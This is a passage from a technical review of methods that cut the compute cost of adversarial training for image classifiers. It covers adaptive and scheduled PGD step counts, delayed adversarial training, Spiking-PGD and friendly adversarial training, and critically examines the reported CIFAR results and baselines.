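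The target r has to suit the task. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts tried 15 values per setting, which takes far more compute than one adaptive run saves. In five repeated runs, the best compromise was around 0.9 at 8/255 and 0.88 at 16/255, so a new user could start from these. High targets made K rise steadily to 15, and low targets mostly kept it at one. With the best targets, training began with few steps and added a modest number later. The distortion fell during training, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that long attacks matter mainly in the later epochs.

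The times in the table exclude the ordinary training that came first. For CIFAR-100, the instructions that Tsiligkaridis and Roberts published with their code specify 160 epochs of it, which would take about 36 minutes at the speed implied by the straight line. Adding this time to both methods raises the relative time of FW-AT-Adapt from 30% to 59%, so the full reported saving applies only to someone who already has a trained network.

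### Adding steps when the gradient grows

*Gradient-Guided Dynamic Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) builds on the "free" method of Shafahi and colleagues, which runs each batch through the network r times and updates both the weights and the perturbation on every pass. Many of these repetitions seem wasted early in training, and with r = 8, robustness rose unevenly from epoch to epoch. Dynamic Efficient Adversarial Training (DEAT) therefore begins with one repetition, which amounts to training on images with at most random noise, and adds more later.

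In its simplest versions, DEAT adds a repetition every three epochs or whenever training accuracy exceeds 40%. Both rules require some knowledge of the task. On CIFAR-100, which is harder, the threshold had to be lowered from 40% to 20%. *LAS-AT* (2022) similarly argues that hand-designed attack strategies with several stages require much expertise and improve robustness only a little, so it trains a second network to choose the attack settings.

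M-DEAT, the automatic version, uses the size of the gradient. Over each epoch, it adds up the absolute gradients of all pixels in all training images:

$$l_X = \sum_{x \in X} \|\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\|_1$$

The number of repetitions rises to two after the first epoch. At the end of the second epoch, M-DEAT sets a threshold of γ·l_X, where γ is 1 or 1.01. Whenever l_X exceeds the threshold in a later epoch, M-DEAT adds one repetition and resets the threshold to γ times the new value. The only extra computation is a sum, because the attack has already computed the gradients.

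Wang, Zhang and colleagues argue that a small gradient means the example is close to a local maximum. This is true of a maximum inside the ball, but at the edge the gradient can be large even when the attack can no longer increase the loss. In the two-pixel example with a gradient of (3, −1), the absolute gradients add up to 4 at both points, while FOSC distinguishes the unfinished attack at (1, 1) from the finished one at (1, −1). A small l_X guarantees a small FOSC, because FOSC cannot exceed 2ε‖g‖₁. But a large l_X may only mean that the loss has become steeper, so it is a crude sign that the attack needs more steps.

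The experiments train a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with two recipes. The short one lasts about ten epochs and uses a cyclic learning rate and half-precision arithmetic, and the long one lasts 50 epochs. PGD-7 is the reference, and retention is measured under CW-20, a 20-step version of the C&W attack.

| Recipe | Training | Clean accuracy | PGD-100 | CW-20 | Minutes | Retention | Relative time |
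|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | PGD-7 | 70.90% | 43.17% | 41.01% | 15.1 | 100% | 100% |
| Short | M-DEAT | 79.88% | 43.38% | 43.36% | 6.0 | 106% | 40% |
| Short | FGSM, random start | 78.45% | 43.86% | 43.04% | 5.6 | 105% | 37% |
| Long | PGD-7 | 80.07% | 49.03% | 47.95% | 158.8 | 100% | 100% |
| Long | M-DEAT | 84.57% | 47.81% | 47.58% | 100.5 | 99% | 63% |
| Long | FGSM, random start | 81.99% | 45.77% | 45.74% | 40.3 | 95% | 25% |

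The 106% retention in the short recipe is weak evidence about M-DEAT, because PGD-7 was undertrained after ten epochs, as its clean accuracy of 70.90% shows, and one-step training did about as well as M-DEAT in slightly less time. The same holds on CIFAR-100 with a larger network, where CW-20 accuracy was 23.08% for M-DEAT, 22.93% for FGSM and 20.01% for PGD-7.

The long recipe is a better test. M-DEAT kept 98% of the reference's robust accuracy under PGD-100 and 99% under CW-20, with 4.5 points more clean accuracy. The "free" method's training time rises by about 20 minutes with each repetition, which suggests that M-DEAT averaged almost five passes per batch. PGD-2 takes three passes, or about 61 minutes at that rate, but the comparison doesn't include it. Without that baseline or a test with AutoAttack, M-DEAT's advantage over a fixed short attack remains unproven.

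Wang, Zhang and colleagues also used the gradient rule to set the number of steps in other methods. With ordinary PGD training, it cut training time by 9% and left robustness unchanged, although they also enlarged the steps from 2/255 to 10/255. With TRADES, it cut training time by 26% and lowered robust accuracy by 0.3 points under both attacks. The largest cut was 65%, with MART, a training loss that gives more weight to images the model misclassifies. However, robust accuracy dropped from 54.23% to 48.98% under PGD-100 and from 48.60% to 45.88% under CW-20. The rule probably added too few steps with MART. Its threshold comes from a single early epoch, and a high value there can keep the attack short for a long time.

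The same sum of gradients, l_X, can detect catastrophic overfitting. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained with FGSM and an oversized step of 12/255, l_X rose sharply at epoch 23, just as robustness collapsed. Over five random seeds, they compared two rules for stopping such runs in time. Stopping when l_X began to rise much faster gave 41.80 ± 0.7% robust accuracy under PGD-100. Stopping based on regular tests with a five-step PGD attack, as Wong and colleagues do, gave 40.47 ± 2.4%. The gradient rule stopped about four epochs earlier on average and gave 2.5 points less clean accuracy.

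## How much compute does a preset schedule of steps save?

FW-AT-Adapt and DEAT adjust the number of attack steps based on measurements taken during training. A preset schedule needs no such measurements because it fixes the number for every epoch in advance. On CIFAR-10, a steady rise from 2 steps to 10 matched the robust accuracy of PGD-10 in 62% of PGD-10's training time. Training on clean images for roughly the first half of the run matched it in 53%. These savings are less impressive when compared with a well-tuned fixed attack. In experiments by Tsiligkaridis and Roberts, PGD-5 also matched PGD-10's robust accuracy, in 57% of the training time.

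### From a few large steps to many small ones

Ye, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Amata*, raise the number of steps K in a straight line over T epochs and shrink the step size α to match:

$$K_t = K_{\min} + (K_{\max}-K_{\min})\,\frac{t}{T}, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\tau}{K_t}$$

On CIFAR-10, Amata raises the number of steps, K, from 2 to 10 and keeps their total length, τ, at 20/255, which is 2.5 times the radius of 8/255. Training therefore begins with two steps of 10/255, each longer than the radius, and ends with about ten steps of 2/255. Unlike the attacks in the curriculum of Cai and colleagues, even Amata's first attack can move a pixel to the edge and, if the gradient changes sign, bring it back past its original value.

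The average number of steps is about 6. By the K+1 rule this makes 7 passes per batch instead of 11, or 64% of the compute of PGD-10. The formula gives fractional step counts, and a program that rounds them down would average 5.5 steps and use 59%. The measured time falls between the two. Ye and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18 for 100 epochs:

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | Seconds | Retention | Relative time |
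|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 85.27% | 47.31% | 23,108 | 100% | 100% |
| Amata, 2 to 10 steps | 85.52% | 47.62% | 14,309 | 101% | 62% |
| Dynamic training with FOSC | 85.29% | 47.75% | 26,127 | 101% | 113% |
| PGD-2 | 90.16% | 31.70% | 6,913 | 67% | 30% |

Amata loses no robustness here, at least under PGD-20. Ye and colleagues report no AutoAttack results, and they ran their C&W attack with a perturbation setting of 0.5 instead of 8/255, so the C&W scores are weak evidence of robustness at the usual radius. The table also gives the training time that was missing for Wang and colleagues' dynamic method, which was indeed slower than PGD-10.

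The PGD-2 row makes the schedule look more necessary than it is. Ye and colleagues give a step size of 2/255 for PGD training, so two steps move a pixel by at most half the radius. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's PGD-2 model did far better with longer steps. The obvious baseline would be Amata's opening attack, two steps of 10/255, kept up for all 100 epochs, which would take half as long as Amata. A fixed attack of five or six steps of matching length would show whether increasing the number of steps during training contributes anything. Ye and colleagues tested neither attack.

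### Where "one third to one half" comes from

Ye and colleagues claim that Amata needs around 1/3 to 1/2 of the computational time of traditional methods. The full CIFAR-10 runs don't support this, since 62% is well above one half. The claim does fit the time each method took to reach a chosen robust accuracy:

| Dataset and target | Baseline | Baseline time | Amata's time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
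| CIFAR-10, 45% | PGD-10 | 6,944 s | 3,045 s | 44% |
| CIFAR-10, 45% | Dynamic training with FOSC | 8,385 s | 3,045 s | 36% |
| Caltech256, 28% | PGD-20 | 4,956 s | 3,403 s | 69% |
| ImageNet, 30% | "Free" method | 1,318 min | 948 min | 72% |

The figure of about one third is relative to dynamic training, which is already slower than PGD-10. On Caltech256, a collection of photographs in 257 categories, K rises only from 10 to 20, so there is less compute to save.

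Measuring time to a target also favours any schedule that starts with fast epochs. PGD-10 took 231 seconds per epoch, so it reached 45% after about 30 epochs. If Amata followed its 100-epoch schedule in this run, it reached 45% after about 33 epochs, while still using fewer than five steps. In that case, the two methods learned at about the same rate per epoch, and the measured time excludes Amata's slower later epochs, which are needed to produce the final model.

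Ye and colleagues ran Amata on ImageNet only in combination with the "free" method of Shafahi and colleagues, not with ordinary PGD. The number of times each batch passes through the network rises from 2 to 4 during training, whereas the original "free" method always uses 4. This should take three quarters of the compute, close to the measured 72%. After 22 epochs, a ResNet-50 trained this way had 31.0% accuracy under PGD-50, which is 99% of the 31.3% reached with the "free" method alone, and its clean accuracy was 0.9 points lower.

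There is less evidence for three other combinations. Amata reached 94% robust accuracy on MNIST in about half the usual time when combined with *You Only Propagate Once*. It reached 58% about 1.5 times faster with ATTA, a method that carries perturbations over from one epoch to the next. Ye and colleagues weakened the attack early in one-step training by using a fixed starting point, and reported reaching 72% under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10 twice as fast. Wong and colleagues measured only 46% for that method when it was fully trained, so the 72% probably isn't robust accuracy on test images at 8/255.

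### What optimal control can justify

Optimal control is the mathematics of steering a system over time at the lowest total cost. Ye and colleagues treat the weights θ as the system and the attack settings as the controls, and look for the schedule that minimises

$$\Phi(\theta_T) + \int_0^T \gamma K_s\, ds$$

Φ is the loss on adversarial examples at the end of training, and γ is the penalty for each attack step. With γ = 0, the schedule can use any number of steps without penalty. A higher γ favors using fewer steps, even if the final model is somewhat worse.

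Pontryagin's maximum principle gives a condition that every optimal schedule must meet. At each moment, the chosen settings must maximise

$$H = p^{\top}F - \gamma K$$

where F is the direction in which training on the current attack moves the weights, and p measures how much a small movement of the weights now would lower the final loss. In other words, an extra step is worth taking only while its contribution to final robustness exceeds its price. The condition also works when K must be a whole number, which rules out methods based on derivatives. But it is a necessary condition, so a schedule can satisfy it without being the best one. And p depends on the rest of training, so nobody can compute it exactly for a real network while training is still under way.

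For this reason Ye and colleagues solve the problem for a toy loss with one weight θ and one input x:

$$\ell(\theta,x) = \frac{\theta^2}{2} - \frac{(x-\theta)^2}{\theta^2+1}$$

The curvature in x increases as training brings θ towards zero. If the steps must add up to τ, the optimal number of steps is

$$K_t^* = \frac{2\tau}{\theta_0^2 e^{-2t}+1}$$

where θ₀ is the initial weight. This rises over time, as in Amata, but in a straight line only at the start. With θ₀ = 2 and τ = 5, it goes from 2 to almost 10 over a run of length 3, and has already passed 8 halfway through. A linear schedule would be at 6.

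A more serious weakness of the example is that it gives no reason to add steps. The optimal step size is (1 + θ²)/2, and a single step of that size from x = 0 lands on the maximum, at x = θ, so the remaining steps change nothing. K rises only because the step size falls while the total length must stay at τ. Without that constraint, one step per update would give the same weights with less compute. The example does support shrinking the step size as the loss gets steeper. Ye and colleagues present it only as qualitative motivation.

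They also derive a score for comparing schedules on real networks. It estimates how far the current settings fall short of the best ones over a short interval, and zero is ideal. On MNIST, Amata with 5 to 40 steps scored 0.54, PGD-40 1.20 and PGD-10 7.82. Robust accuracy gave the same ranking, at 91.47%, 90.56% and 68.07%, and Amata took 64% as long as PGD-40. However, PGD-10 probably did badly because its ten steps of size 0.01 could cover only a third of the 0.3 radius. PGD-2 on CIFAR-10 had the same problem.

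The score covers only one short interval ahead and compares only a few schedules, so it can't show that a straight line is the best shape. Ye and colleagues also tried a curve that rises quickly and then flattens, which is closer to the toy solution, but it did no better on MNIST. Their convergence theorem doesn't show that a straight line is best either, because it assumes the same strong concavity as Wang and colleagues' theorem.

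### Clean images instead of early attacks

If weak attacks are enough early in training, attacks may be unnecessary at that stage. Gupta and colleagues tested a fully trained WideResNet-28x10 on adversarial examples made with its weights from earlier epochs. The network classified examples from the first epochs almost as accurately as clean images. Training on those examples could still have helped the network, so Gupta and colleagues removed them from training and measured the effect.

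Their method, delayed adversarial training, uses clean images at first and then switches to PGD-10 for the rest of the run. The switch comes once an epoch's training loss is within D% of its average over the previous W epochs. W and D need tuning, so the rule doesn't fully automate the choice of when to switch. A simpler version fixes the switching epoch in advance. In both versions, the switch should come after clean accuracy levels off but before the learning rate drops.

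| Dataset and network | Hours, PGD-10 | Hours, delayed | Robust accuracy, PGD-10 | Robust accuracy, delayed | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28x10 | 14.7 | 7.8 | 48.5% | 49.7% | 53% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 6.8 | 3.7 | 41.0% | 41.1% | 54% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 37.0% | 40.4% | 64% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 15.2% | 15.2% | 58% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 14.2% | 14.2% | 54% |

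The delayed start did not reduce robustness in any of these comparisons, and clean accuracy changed by between −1.0 and +2.4 points. On MNIST, the method cut training time by only 14%. One weakness is that the test attack was PGD-10, the same as in training. However, Gupta and colleagues also found comparable robustness against attacks with up to 100 steps and with other radii.

The 3.4-point gain on ResNet-18 is probably due mostly to overfitting in the baseline. When Gupta and colleagues stopped both runs soon after the first drop in the learning rate, standard training rose to 40.6% and the delayed version to 41.1%. On the WideResNet, early stopping widened the gap, with the delayed version reaching 53.6% and standard training 49.2%. The delayed run took 4.1 hours, compared with 10.9 for standard training. ResNet-50 was the only case where the delayed version did worse, at 41.6% compared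 with 42.3%.

*Reducing Adversarial Training Cost with Gradient Approximation* (Gong, 2023) combines the delayed start with an attack that computes the image gradient J once, at the clean image. At later steps, the attack estimates the gradient as J + Hδ, where δ is the current perturbation and H is approximated by the outer product of J with itself. This estimate equals J multiplied by the number 1 + J·δ. As long as that number is positive, the gradient's signs never change, and ten steps of 1/255 amount to one step of 10/255. Without the delayed start, the attack kept 96% of the robust accuracy of PGD-10 on a ResNet-50 in 49% of the time. It should have the usual risks of one-step training, and a delayed start would reduce the number of epochs in which they arise.

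*Multi-stage Optimization based Adversarial Training* (2021) cycles through clean images, one-step attacks and multi-step attacks, using the multi-step attacks to prevent catastrophic overfitting. If the three stages were equally long and the multi-step stage used PGD-2, training would average 2 passes per batch, the same as FGSM training.

### Skipping layers inside each step

Amata and the delayed start both leave out whole attack steps. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (Hou, Gao and Liu, 2025) presents Spiking-PGD, which keeps all the steps but skips some of the computation within them. At each layer, it measures the relative change in the layer's input since the previous attack step. If the change is below a threshold ρ, the layer reuses its old output. Otherwise it computes a new one.

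This works because successive steps change the image very little. In an adversarially trained ResNet-18, layer inputs changed by 1 to 9% after the first step and by about 1% or less after the first few. Reusing an output would normally block the gradient at that layer, so Hou and colleagues manually pass the stored gradient back through the layer's weights.

During training, the threshold falls from 0.1 to zero over 200 epochs:

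$$\rho(t) = 0.1\cdot\frac{e^{-\lambda t/200}-e^{-\lambda}}{1-e^{-\lambda}}$$

A larger λ makes it fall faster, so the network skips less. The results on CIFAR-10 also include runs with a constant threshold:

| Threshold | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Retention | Operations counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard PGD) | 80.18% | 48.75% | 100% | 100% |
| Falling, λ = 1 | 85.25% | 43.66% | 90% | 28.4% |
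| Falling, λ = 2 | 82.33% | 47.45% | 97% | 44.1% |
| Falling, λ = 3 | 81.09% | 48.88% | 100% | 55.7% |
| Constant, 0.025 | 80.52% | 48.78% | 100% | 45.2% |
| Constant, 0.03 | 81.38% | 45.37% | 93% | 32.1% |
| Constant, 0.05 | 86.48% | 37.59% | 77% | 14.3% |

Hou and colleagues write that λ = 2 nearly matches standard training with under 30% of the computation, and they kept this claim in the version presented at ICLR 2026. In their table, however, λ = 2 uses 44.1% of the computation. Among the falling thresholds, only λ = 1 uses less than 30%, and it loses five points of robust accuracy.

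The 44.1% figure is the share of operations that the network carries out in full during the attack. Hou and colleagues report no measured training times. The backward pass still goes through every layer, including the skipped ones, so if the count covers only forward passes, the real saving is much smaller. For a seven-step attack, the forward passes take 7 units of arithmetic, the backward passes another 7 and the weight update 3, for a total of 17. Cutting the forward passes to 44.1% leaves 13.1 units, or 77% of the original. Comparing and storing the layer inputs takes further time.

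The number of steps, seven, is inferred from the last row of the table. The unrounded figure there is exactly one seventh, which suggests that the network computed the first of seven steps in full and reused everything afterwards. If so, the gradient also stays the same, and the attack is effectively a single long step. The falling schedules start with an even higher threshold, so they probably begin as one-step training. In these runs, robust accuracy dropped sharply between epochs 25 and 50 and recovered as the threshold fell, which looks like catastrophic overfitting that the stronger attacks later repaired.

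The falling threshold has no clear advantage over a constant one. A constant threshold of 0.025 used about as many operations as the falling threshold with λ = 2 and gave 1.3 points higher robust accuracy. But constant thresholds are hard to set. Raising the threshold from 0.03 to 0.035 increased the operations from 32% to 52%, while robust accuracy fell to 41.15%. The operations probably increased because a less robust network reacts more strongly to each attack step, so its layer inputs exceed the threshold more often.

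### How long the strong phase has to last

Most of the savings come from the early epochs. When Amata raises the number of steps from 2 to 10, 75% of the steps saved come in the first half of training. For the delayed start, the training times imply that both the WideResNet and the ResNet-50 switched from clean images to adversarial training around epoch 85 of 155 on CIFAR-10, so about 90% of the saving comes in the first half. An epoch on clean images takes less time than an epoch of any attack, and on the WideResNet it takes 15% of the time of a PGD-10 epoch. Amata's first epoch uses 27% as many passes as a PGD-10 epoch.

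A later switch would save more compute, but it can reduce robustness. When Gupta and colleagues switched at epoch 102 or 120, after the learning rate had dropped, both clean and robust accuracy were lower. They conclude that training fully on clean images before switching is not feasible.

The main problem is probably the low learning rate during the adversarial phase, rather than the phase's length. A switch at epoch 102 leaves 53 epochs of PGD-10, and the early-stopped WideResNet did very well with only about 30, judging by its training time. But the WideResNet began its adversarial phase at the full learning rate. With the switch at epoch 102, the rate after epoch 105 was a hundredth of its initial value, too low for the weights to adapt much to a new kind of image.

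Other experiments fit this reading. *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023) recommends switching between epochs 110 and 140, after the first drop in the learning rate but before the second. This seems to contradict Gupta and colleagues, but their first two drops were only five epochs apart. *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need* (2020) starts from a model fully trained on clean images, raises the learning rate gradually from a low value, then lowers it quickly. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts also began with trained networks and needed only 30 adversarial epochs. In *Ignition Phase*, Wang and colleagues saw considerable robustness within a few epochs of the switch, sometimes within one, and attributed this to features the network had already learned from clean images.

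Spiking-PGD gives some evidence that the length of the final phase also matters. With λ = 3, the threshold is below 0.025, the level at which a constant threshold lost nothing, for the last 117 epochs, and robust accuracy is 48.88%. With λ = 2 this phase lasts 95 epochs and accuracy is 47.45%, and with λ = 1 it lasts 71 epochs and accuracy is 43.66%. The λ = 1 run also spent the longest time on attacks close to a single step, so its network may have had more damage to repair than one trained on clean images.

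## What happens when the attack stops once the model is fooled?

Amata and delayed adversarial training give every image in an epoch the same number of attack steps, but PGD may change the model's prediction on one image in a single step, need six steps on another and fail on a third. *Friendly adversarial training* checks the prediction before each step and ends the attack on an image at the first wrong prediction, or a few steps later. Zhang, Xu and colleagues introduced it in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, mainly to improve clean accuracy, with the saved steps as a by-product.

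At the usual radius, stopping the attack early raised clean accuracy by half a point to six points and mostly changed robust accuracy by a point or less in either direction. It also removes perhaps a third of the attack steps. But this shortens training only if the program stops processing images whose attack has ended, and a fixed five-step attack may save as much.

### What PGD does after it has succeeded

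PGD-10 runs all ten steps even if the model is fooled earlier. If the second step changes the model's answer from "bird" to "deer", the remaining eight keep raising the loss, and the model ends up classifying the image as a deer with high confidence. When every image gets the full attack, attacked images of birds and deer end up among images of the other class. Zhang, Xu and colleagues call this *cross-over mixture*. They argue that a model trained to fit all these images loses accuracy on clean ones, and that at large attack radii it may hardly learn at all.

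To illustrate the mixture, they trained an eight-layer network on clean CIFAR-10 images of birds and deer and plotted the output of its seventh layer in two dimensions. The clean images formed two separate groups. PGD-20 mixed the groups thoroughly, while an attack that stopped at the first wrong answer left them mostly apart. A Wide ResNet trained on all ten classes gave similar plots for deer, horses and trucks.

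This evidence is weaker than it looks, because both networks had apparently trained only on clean images, and we should expect a successful attack on such a network to move its internal features towards another class. The mixing also depends on the network's current weights. A bird whose pixels change by 8 brightness levels still looks like a bird, so a network with other weights can separate it from the deer, and networks do learn this for many images through standard adversarial training. The pictures therefore mainly suggest that full attacks are hard to learn from early in training.

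### The least loss among misclassified points

Instead of the point in the ε-ball with the highest loss, friendly adversarial training looks for the point with the *lowest* loss among those that the model gets wrong by a clear margin ρ:

$$\tilde{x} = \arg\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(\theta, x', y) - \min_{y'} L(\theta, x', y') \ge \rho$$

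Here y′ runs over all classes, so the second loss is the one for the model's preferred answer. With cross-entropy, the loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, and the condition becomes

$$\log \frac{p_{\text{top}}}{p_y} \ge \rho$$

With ρ = 0.7, for example, the winning class must be about twice as probable as the correct one. If there are only two classes, the correct class has a probability of one third at the friendly example, and the loss is 1.1. A full attack might instead push that probability down to 2%, where the loss is 3.9.

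The friendly example still affects the weights considerably. For cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the correct class's score has size 1 − p_y, which is 0.67 for the friendly example and 0.98 for the full attack. Stopping early therefore reduces the influence of the images that the model gets most badly wrong, so the other images account for more of each update.

When the ball contains no misclassified point, the objective has no solution, so Zhang, Xu and colleagues use the point with the highest loss, as standard adversarial training does.

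### PGD-K-τ on three images

In practice, the method does not solve this minimisation. It runs ordinary PGD and stops it early. The algorithm, PGD-K-τ, takes at most K steps per image and allows τ further steps after the first wrong answer:

1. Start from the clean image.
2. Check the model's answer. If it is wrong and τ is zero, stop.
3. If it is wrong and τ is above zero, reduce τ by one.
4. Take an ordinary PGD step. Unless this was step K, return to the check.

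With τ = K, this is the same as PGD-K. The table shows how many steps three images receive when K is 10, provided that the model's answer stays wrong once it has changed. (If a further step happens to restore the correct answer, τ does not decrease until the answer is wrong again.)

| Image | τ = 0 | τ = 1 | τ = 2 | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model already wrong on the clean image | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
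| Attack succeeds at step 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| Attack never succeeds | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Average | 4.3 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 10 |

With τ = 0, the model trains on the unchanged version of any image it already misclassifies. A barely trained network gets most images wrong, so friendly training starts almost like training on clean images, and the attacks become longer as accuracy rises. This resembles the delayed start of Gupta and colleagues, except that each image switches to adversarial training at its own time and nobody has to choose a switching epoch.

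Early stopping also limits the size of the perturbation, as the second image shows. Zhang, Xu and colleagues use steps of 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.8 brightness levels. Three steps from the clean image can change a pixel by at most 5.4 levels, while five can reach the limit of 8. The third image receives the full attack for every value of τ, so the method never weakens training on images that the model classifies robustly.

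Zhang, Xu and colleagues treat τ times the step size, which is a change in pixel values, as an approximation of the margin ρ, which is a difference in loss. But two extra steps may raise the loss a lot on one image and very little on another, so a fixed τ gives different images different margins.

### Why a single misclassified point is enough for the bound

The theoretical support for the method is an upper bound on the *adversarial risk*, the probability that the ball around a random image contains a point that the model gets wrong:

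$$R_{\text{rob}} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[L^*(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

If the ball contains any misclassified points, L* is the lowest loss among them plus ρ. Otherwise, L* is the highest loss in the ball.

The bound requires a loss that is never negative and is at least 1 whenever the model is wrong. Cross-entropy with base-2 logarithms meets this condition, because the correct class has a probability of at most one half when the model is wrong. If an image's ball contains a misclassified point, the image adds 1 to the count of failures, and even the lowest loss among its misclassified points is at least 1. If the ball contains no such point, the image adds 0, and its loss is at least 0. Each image's loss is therefore at least as large as the amount it adds to the count, and averaging over all images gives the bound.

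This argument does not need the first term, since a misclassified clean image is already a misclassified point in its own ball. Zhang, Xu and colleagues include the term because they split the risk, as TRADES does, into errors on clean images and correct answers that an attack can change. Their bound is tighter than one that uses the highest loss for every image. However, a tighter bound does not prove that training on it gives a more robust model, because a loss can closely match the current error rate and still produce poor weight updates.

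The proof also assumes that training uses a misclassified point whenever one exists, but PGD can miss it. Suppose that adversarial examples exist for 40 of 100 images and that PGD finds 30 of them, each just past the boundary with a loss of 1. On the other 70 images, and on all the clean ones, the model gives the correct class a probability of 99%. The two terms then add up to about 0.32, although the true risk is 0.40. The bound still holds, but the quantity that training computes and lowers is no longer an upper bound on the true risk.

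Published models differ in how large this gap is. Croce and Hein attacked the original TRADES model with 100 iterations of their cross-entropy version of PGD and measured a robust accuracy of 55.28%. All four parts of AutoAttack together lowered it to 53.08%, so PGD had missed adversarial examples on at least 2% of the images. On a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues, robust accuracy was 79.67% under PGD and 40.22% under AutoAttack. The attacks used in standard adversarial training also miss adversarial examples, and early stopping doesn't directly make this worse, because it ends an attack only after the attack has succeeded.

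### How many steps to take after the first success

Zhang, Xu and colleagues tried every τ from 0 to 10 on CIFAR-10 with a small eight-layer network and a ResNet-18. They trained each for 80 epochs with K = 10 and ε = 8/255, and repeated every setting five times. Clean accuracy fell steadily as τ increased. Robust accuracy rose until about τ = 2, then levelled off. Both networks showed this pattern under FGSM, PGD with 10, 20 and 100 steps, and C&W.

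The levelling off is consistent with the step size. With τ = 2, an image that fools the model at the third step already gets enough steps to reach the edge of the ball. Further steps mostly raise the loss on images the model gets wrong anyway, which gives those images more influence on the weights. This probably explains why clean accuracy continues to fall. A different step size would move the point where robustness levels off, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues note that the useful range of τ also depends on K. For their settings, they recommend a τ from 0 to 3.

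They also present friendly training as a curriculum that needs no schedule. They object that the curricula of Cai and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues require someone to decide when to make the attack harder. In friendly training, the attack lengthens by itself as the model improves. However, their main results also use a hand-made schedule for τ, which starts at 0 and increases by one at epochs 50 and 90 of 120 for the standard loss, at epochs 30, 50 and 70 of 85 for TRADES, and at epochs 20, 40, 60 and 80 for MART.

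### Stopping at a probability instead of a step count

Sitawarin and colleagues developed a similar method independently. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through Progressive Hardening* (2020), they called it adversarial training with early stopping. The final version of the same paper, *SAT*, calls it P-SAT. It stops the attack according to the gap between the most probable wrong class and the correct one:

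$$g(x) = \max_{j \ne y} p_j(x) - p_y(x)$$

The gap is −1 when the model gives the correct answer a probability of 1, 0 on the decision boundary and 1 when the model gives a wrong answer a probability of 1. P-SAT takes PGD steps on an image until the gap exceeds a threshold q, which rises from 0 to 1 during training. When q = 0, the attack stops at the first wrong answer, like PGD-K-τ with τ = 0. Once q reaches 1, every image receives the full attack because the gap can't exceed 1.

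If there are only two classes, the threshold is equivalent to a limit on the loss. The wrong class then has probability 1 − p_y, so the gap is 1 − 2p_y, and

$$g(x) \le q \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad L \le -\log\frac{1-q}{2}$$

The limit is 0.69 for q = 0, 1.39 for q = 0.5 and 3.00 for q = 0.9. Sitawarin and colleagues prove that a gradient attack that stops at the threshold can solve this limited problem exactly when there are two classes, but with more classes, stopping there is only a heuristic.

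A probability gap is a more direct measure of how wrong the model is than a step count, and its meaning depends less on the step size. The last step can still carry the image well past the threshold, because P-SAT checks the gap before each step. P-SAT also returns to full attacks well before the last epoch, while friendly adversarial training keeps stopping attacks early until the end. Any advantage of P-SAT over standard training must therefore come from the weaker attacks at the start.

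Sitawarin and colleagues attribute the advantage to a smoother loss surface, where a small change in the weights changes the gradient for the weights less. A second version of their method, H-SAT, measures this curvature directly and stops the attack when it becomes too large. H-SAT takes more compute and mostly did slightly worse, partly because the curvature is low both for very easy images and for badly misclassified ones. Networks trained with either version ended on smoother surfaces than those trained with full attacks.

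The evidence that this smoothness improves generalisation is weak. Sitawarin and colleagues measured the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images over the last 20 epochs. It was 2.42 ± 0.18 points for standard training and 2.33 ± 0.24 for P-SAT, so the two gaps are indistinguishable.

### The original results and their baselines

Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested stopping the attack early with three training losses on CIFAR-10. All the models in this table trained at a radius of about 8/255. The models trained with the standard loss are WideResNet-32-10s, and the others are WideResNet-34-10s. λ is the weight of the TRADES penalty.

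| Loss | Attack in training | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Full | 87.30% | 45.80% | 46.80% |
| Standard | Early stopping | 89.34% | 46.13% | 46.82% |
| TRADES, λ = 1 | Full | 88.64% | 49.14% | not reported |
| TRADES, λ = 1 | Early stopping | 89.94% | 49.70% | 49.35% |
| TRADES, λ = 6 | Full | 84.92% | 56.61% | 54.47% |
| TRADES, λ = 6 | Early stopping | 86.60% | 55.98% | 54.29% |
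| MART | Full | 83.62% | 58.24% | 53.67% |
| MART | Early stopping | 86.40% | 57.89% | 52.28% |

Clean accuracy rises by 1.3 to 2.8 points in all four comparisons. Under PGD-20, retention is between 99% and 101%. The one clear loss is with MART under C&W, where robust accuracy drops by 1.4 points. (Training with early stopping at 16/255 instead gives more robustness and less clean accuracy.)

Zhang, Xu and colleagues did not train any of the full-attack models themselves. They took the figures for standard training from Wang and colleagues and those for TRADES from the TRADES paper, and for MART they tested a published model. They also retested the published TRADES model with λ = 6 using random starts. The difference under PGD-20 was about the same, with 57.18% for full attacks and 56.65% for early stopping. So the testing was reasonably fair, but the training recipes differ in more than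 attack length.

This matters a great deal for the standard loss. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that ordinary PGD training could match nearly all the improvements that newer methods had claimed over it, just by ending the training run at the right epoch. This is separate from stopping the attack on each image early. The 45.80% is therefore a weak baseline.

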